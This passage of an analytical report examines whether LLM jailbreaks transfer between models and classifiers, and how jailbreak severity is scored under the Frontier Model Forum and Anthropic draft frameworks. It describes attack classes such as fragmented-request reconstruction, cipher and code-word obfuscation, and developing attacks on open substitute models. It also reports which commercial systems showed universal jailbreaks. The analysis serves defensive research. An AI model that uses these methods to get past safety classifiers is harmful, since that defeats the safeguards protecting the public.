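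Classifiers built from the same model can differ in how well they resist attacks. McKenzie and colleagues compared ShieldGemma, a classifier that Google made by fine-tuning its Gemma 2 model, with an ordinary Gemma 2 given a few worked examples. The ordinary Gemma 2 resisted attacks better overall, and none of the three standard attacks they tried got the most harmful requests past it. This suggests that an attacker can't predict a classifier's weaknesses from its base model alone.

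One result for disguised answers points the other way. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that a disguise developed against one Anthropic classifier also almost always got a fine-tuned model's answers past the other classifiers tested. The model had learned the disguise through fine-tuning, so this is little evidence about attacks that have to explain the disguise in the prompt, where an exchange classifier can read it.

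### New guarded models

The experiment by Fu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of reconstruction. Many of the models they tested were vulnerable to fragmented requests, but to very different degrees. Fu and colleagues didn't develop the prompts on one model before trying them on the others, so the experiment measures a common weakness more than transfer.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* offers a more general explanation of why jailbreaks transfer. In tests of 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models, an attack was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model, and if the two models represented harmless text in similar ways internally.

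This correlation could have another cause, such as two developers using similar safety training. The researchers therefore trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless questions. The models' internal representations became more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred between them more often. This is fairly good evidence that similarity itself matters, although imitation could have changed other things. Training a small model on a larger one from the same family barely changed how similar they were, perhaps because the two had already learned from much the same data.

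In the study, attacks written in cipher transferred far less often than attacks that gave the model a persona, so output obfuscation is probably harder for an attacker to reuse. The researchers suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

A simpler explanation is that some of the models couldn't read the ciphers, as Zhu and colleagues found with weaker Claude models. If ability is the main obstacle, ciphers should transfer better among strong models than they did in this study. The result may not extend to code words such as "food flavorings", which are ordinary language and don't have to be decoded letter by letter. The study also tested models without separate classifiers, so it doesn't show whether classifiers would have caught the harmful answers.

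Transfer can also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks aimed at large models also work on small ones. If they do, a developer can run a suspicious prompt on a small model first and check the output. Reconstruction might defeat this safeguard, since a small model that can't join the pieces will give a harmless answer to a prompt that draws a harmful one from the large model.

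Jailbreaks have also transferred from small models to large ones. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview from September 2026, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that, in the words of the programme's summary, "transferred straight to frontier systems".

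The summary doesn't name the models, so this may not be a new finding. In 2023, Fredrikson and other researchers reported that attacks developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. The *Draft Models* paper reports that those attacks succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and the first Claude. Those models are now several generations old, and the results predate Anthropic's classifiers. The results show that attackers can develop attacks on a model they run themselves, where no company can log the failures, but not that this is enough to beat a current system.

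### Other developers' systems

McKenzie and colleagues used their open-source pipeline to test transfer to a complete set of safeguards. Their attack succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when they could query the pipeline while developing the attack, and on 33% when they developed it on a substitute.

The two versions of the attack differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much success the attacker loses by practising elsewhere. The pipeline was stricter than a commercial service could be, refusing 15% of a set of harmless requests. It is therefore worrying that an attack developed without any access still succeeded a third of the time. But the guarded model had only 14 billion parameters and the classifiers were even smaller, so this success rate probably doesn't apply to the best-defended commercial systems.

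Timm and colleagues have the broadest evidence on those systems. In July 2026, they ran the same 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques against flagship models from four developers, through each developer's own service. They counted a combination as universal for a model if it reached the 75% mark in at least one domain.

| System | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen combinations |
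|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The expert-chosen combinations show that transfer between developers can be common. Of the 500 combinations, 385 were universal on one of Grok and Gemini and 231 on the other, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to either model. Some individual techniques raised the success rate on both models in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

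None of this transferred to Claude or GPT. None of the 1,000 random combinations succeeded, so the true share of universal jailbreaks in that pool is probably below 0.3%. If the share were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). An attacker who looks only at Grok and Gemini could badly overestimate how well an attack transfers to other developers' models.

Transfer can fail between two versions of one developer's model. Ten expert-chosen combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A developer who strengthens a model's defenses in one domain therefore can't assume that the others improve too.

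Timm and colleagues think the sturdier systems reflect more than a year of work on layered defences. Their study tested each service as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of refusal training. It also left out attacks that adapt to a particular system's responses, such as the UK AISI attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, therefore warns that a model with no universal jailbreak in these tests "is not certified secure".

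The tests also don't settle how well reconstruction or output obfuscation transfers. The pool included encodings, as well as requests hidden in documents or code, and these overlap with both classes. But the published charts replace the names of many individual techniques with numbers to avoid helping attackers, so they can't show which class transfers better.

An attack only has to work on one model that can give the attacker what they want. Timm and colleagues point out that someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. Strong safeguards at one company therefore protect only the information and capabilities that less guarded models lack.

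A claim from July 2026 that a single technique works against all the flagship models remains unverified. The FAR.AI results are some evidence against it, since no combination was universal on all four systems, but the technique may not have been among those tested. It might also get an occasional harmful answer from every model without being universal on any. To confirm the claim, independent testers would have to run the same attack on named versions of each model, with all safeguards on and with questions that its inventors had not tried.

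## How serious a bypass is

A confirmed bypass may do very little harm. Its seriousness depends partly on whether the information it reveals is available elsewhere. If a library patron tricks the library's assistant into revealing how a novel ends, the harm is small when every review already gives the ending away, but greater when the novel is unpublished and the library holds the only manuscript. Seriousness also depends on whether the bypass works for one request or for all of them, and whether any user could stumble on it or only a specialist with a month to work on it.

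An attack success rate measures none of this. Anthropic's threshold for a high-risk vulnerability covers some of it, but it compares the jailbroken model's answers with those of an unguarded model, not with what the attacker could get elsewhere.

### The Frontier Model Forum's four scores

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is a common scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Raters give each jailbreak four scores, each from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, was collecting comments on version 1.0 in November 2026.

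| Score | What zero means | What three means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Help comparable to that of the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model with further instructions | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
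| Ease of discovery | The search takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

Capability gain and scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, while deployment and discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. Raters add the results for severity and likelihood to get a final rating, from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain also limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. A jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use. If it offers a great deal, its rating stays above negligible even when it is narrow or hard to find.

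The Forum says that developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary usage policies and security ratings. It also advises against relying on the draft before comments close on 21 December 2026.

The scores rate a technique, but the damage from an incident also depends on what the model has access to. A jailbroken library assistant that can only talk about books is less dangerous than one that can delete the catalogue. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. This is compatible with using scores as well, because developers deciding what to patch first need a rating before there are any consequences to judge.

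### Help compared with what

Capability gain is the hardest of the four to score because the two ends of its scale use different baselines. A zero means the jailbroken model gives the attacker nothing beyond the tools they already have, and a three means it is as capable as the same model without safeguards. Both scores can fit a weak model, since an attacker might recover everything it can do and still get nothing that a search engine wouldn't provide. The emphasis on help beyond other available means suggests that zero is the right score in that case.

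The gain therefore depends on both how much performance the jailbreak preserves and how good the alternatives are. Suppose the library's assistant gets 72% of endings right under a jailbreak, while a free, downloadable assistant gets 60%. The jailbreak gives the patron a gain of 12 percentage points. If next year's free assistant gets 75%, the gain disappears, even though the jailbreak works as well as before.

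Anthropic illustrates this moving baseline in its own severity scale, an early draft published in July 2026 that closely resembles the Forum's. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

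The baseline also includes other companies' models. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak that gets help with overloading a website scores low if criminals already sell that service or a less guarded model would give the same help. This makes sense for deciding which bypass to fix first, but it can go wrong when several developers apply it at once. Suppose only two libraries hold the unpublished novel, and patrons can trick either library's assistant into revealing the ending. Each trick scores zero because patrons could get the ending from the other library. Yet if both libraries fixed the problem, nobody could learn the ending. Developers could avoid this by also rating what attackers would lose if every known bypass of the same kind were fixed.

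The quality of the answers also affects the gain. Anthropic lowers the score when a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker then has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to provide. For example, a novice who gets five possible answers, only one of them right, can't tell which one to use.

Anthropic separates expertise in the subject from skill with language models. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows the subject. Ease of weaponization, which is roughly what the Forum calls ease of deployment, depends on how much a user has to know about handling models. An attack can require a very skilled user and produce material useful only to beginners, or the reverse.

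### Rating a broad, vague attack and a narrow, precise one

The Forum's scale covers only cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to the library. Suppose one patron has a reconstruction attack that works on every forbidden novel and on the secret answers to the staff quiz. Joining the pieces takes so much of the assistant's effort that its replies are vague. For example, it says that the heroine "finds happiness, at a price", which anyone could guess from the back cover.

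Another patron has an output obfuscation attack that works only on the unpublished novel. After weeks of attempts and a good deal of steering, the assistant retells the whole last chapter accurately under changed names. These are plausible scores for the two attacks:

| Score | Reconstruction attack, many vague answers | Obfuscation attack, one precise answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
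| Capability scope | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 0 |
| Plain total | 8 | 4 |

Adding up the scores would rank the reconstruction attack as twice as serious as the obfuscation attack, although its users learn nothing they couldn't have guessed. If the capability gain score limits how high the overall rating can go, the reconstruction attack drops to the bottom of the scale. The obfuscation attack can't drop that far because its gain score sets a minimum rating, though it should still rank below an attack that scores three on everything.

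The reconstruction attack gets the same verdict under Anthropic's draft, because raters who find no capability gain stop there and file the report as "informational". For the obfuscation attack, raters would add the four scores to get a provisional level. They could raise that level, but not lower it, if the output alone was severe enough to demand a response. Anthropic's example is a new and critical flaw in widely used software, which would justify a higher level even if the technique was narrow or unreliable.

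Both drafts need a special rule for capability gain because an attack with no gain could otherwise still be rated as serious. Anthropic intends each level of its scale to be several times as serious as the one below. If a point on any axis stood for a factor of three, adding scores would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, so scores of 2 and 3 would give 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 243. Risk works roughly this way, because an attack that twice as many people can use, and that does twice the damage each time, is about four times as bad. But a score of zero for capability gain would stand for 3⁰, or 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the rest of the total unchanged.

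The reconstruction attack scores zero only if each answer is judged separately, as it is under Anthropic's definition of capability gain. Suppose the novel has 1,024 plausible endings, and each vague reply rules out half of those that remain. Ten replies to well-chosen questions would leave only one (1,024 / 2¹⁰). A rater who scored each reply separately would give the attack a zero, even though the patron had learned the ending. For attacks that work on many questions, raters should therefore score the best result a patient user could assemble.

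### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model, and it was unavailable for a time. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the government was concerned that jailbreaking a frontier model could put offensive cyber capabilities in the wrong hands and threaten national security. Anthropic restored the model with the additional classifier described earlier.

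The researchers allegedly got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them, according to Resilient Cyber. Anthropic treats these two tasks very differently in the rules it published once the model was back.

| Request | Anthropic's category | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a vulnerability that someone has already identified | Benign | Allow |
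| Find a vulnerability that other models or tools can find | Low-risk dual use | Often allow, but block many requests as a safety margin |
| Find a vulnerability that other widely available models can't easily find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Write an exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Write ransomware | Prohibited | Block |

Anthropic doesn't want to block all searches for vulnerabilities, because it thinks finding them helps defenders, who learn what to fix, more than it helps attackers. It points out that the US government has long taken the same position on responsible disclosure. If many other models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it. By that standard, a bypass that reached only such flaws would be minor, because the user would have got past the safety margin without reaching the material it protects.

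A bypass that reached the hardest flaws, or produced working exploits for them, would be serious by the same standard. Settling the disagreement therefore requires a comparison as well as evidence that the safeguard failed. Someone could give the same code to other widely available models and check which of them find the same flaws and can exploit them.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the alleged jailbreak narrow, but argues that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous. A jailbreak can be narrow in the kinds of task it allows or in the number of targets it works on. A technique that only finds vulnerabilities, but finds them in any program, is narrow only in the first sense. It wouldn't earn the Forum's top score for scope, which requires two unrelated kinds of attack. It would earn some points for breadth under Anthropic's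 draft, which gives a zero only if the technique works on a single vulnerability.

The government had a reasonable argument for acting before anyone had made the comparison. Officials can lift a restriction later, but they can't take back an exploit once an attacker has it. A report of one working bypass is also some evidence that there are others. The people best placed to measure the gain quickly were employees of the company that wanted to keep selling the model, which made their measurements an awkward basis for a national security decision.

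The argument is much weaker as a general rule that a model must have no known bypass. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every frontier system remained vulnerable to jailbreaking, despite measurable improvements. Such a rule would have removed all of them from the market if applied consistently. Applying it to only one model takes a tool away from defenders while attackers can still use its competitors. A restriction would be easier to defend if it depended on capability gain, so that it applied to the models that add the most to what attackers can already do.

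Both severity scales could help with the next dispute of this kind. Anthropic says it wants developers and governments to be able to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. But the companies whose models are rated also belong to the Forum, and each has an interest in finding that a jailbreak of its own model offers little new. Governments would have more reason to trust a score for capability gain if an outside tester had measured it.

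### GPT-5.6 and the effort of finding a bypass

Testers got very different results on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AI Frontiers reports that one got the model to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also found jailbreaks.

These results are compatible, because FAR.AI did not adapt its attacks to the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* frames the question in terms of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. OpenAI's search took more than 700,000 GPU hours. A jailbreak that really needed that much computing would score zero for ease of discovery on the Forum's scale, however much help it gave.

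Privileged access, such as the ban-exempt accounts that the UK institute used for its automated attack, lowers the score in the same way. The institute's success shows that such an attack is possible, but it is weaker evidence that most criminals could carry one out.

Anthropic scores a jailbreak's discoverability at zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. The score rises to three as soon as someone publishes the finished prompt, even though neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed. A low rating can therefore depend on a few people keeping the technique secret, and a developer who postpones a patch because of that rating is relying on them to keep doing so.

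The hours that testers record are also easy to misread. If an expert takes 30 hours to find a jailbreak, then 30 hours were enough for that expert, but someone else might get there sooner. Suppose a search has the same chance of success in every hour and takes 30 hours on average. The chance of finding the jailbreak within t hours is

P(found) = 1 − e^(−t/30).

One person who searches for five hours has about a 15% chance of succeeding. If ten people search independently for five hours each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81%. Real searchers share ideas and repeat one another's mistakes, so these exact figures don't apply to them, but a popular model attracts far more than ten people.

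The effort needed to find a jailbreak can still distinguish one safeguard from another. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, since capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvement to investment in safeguards.
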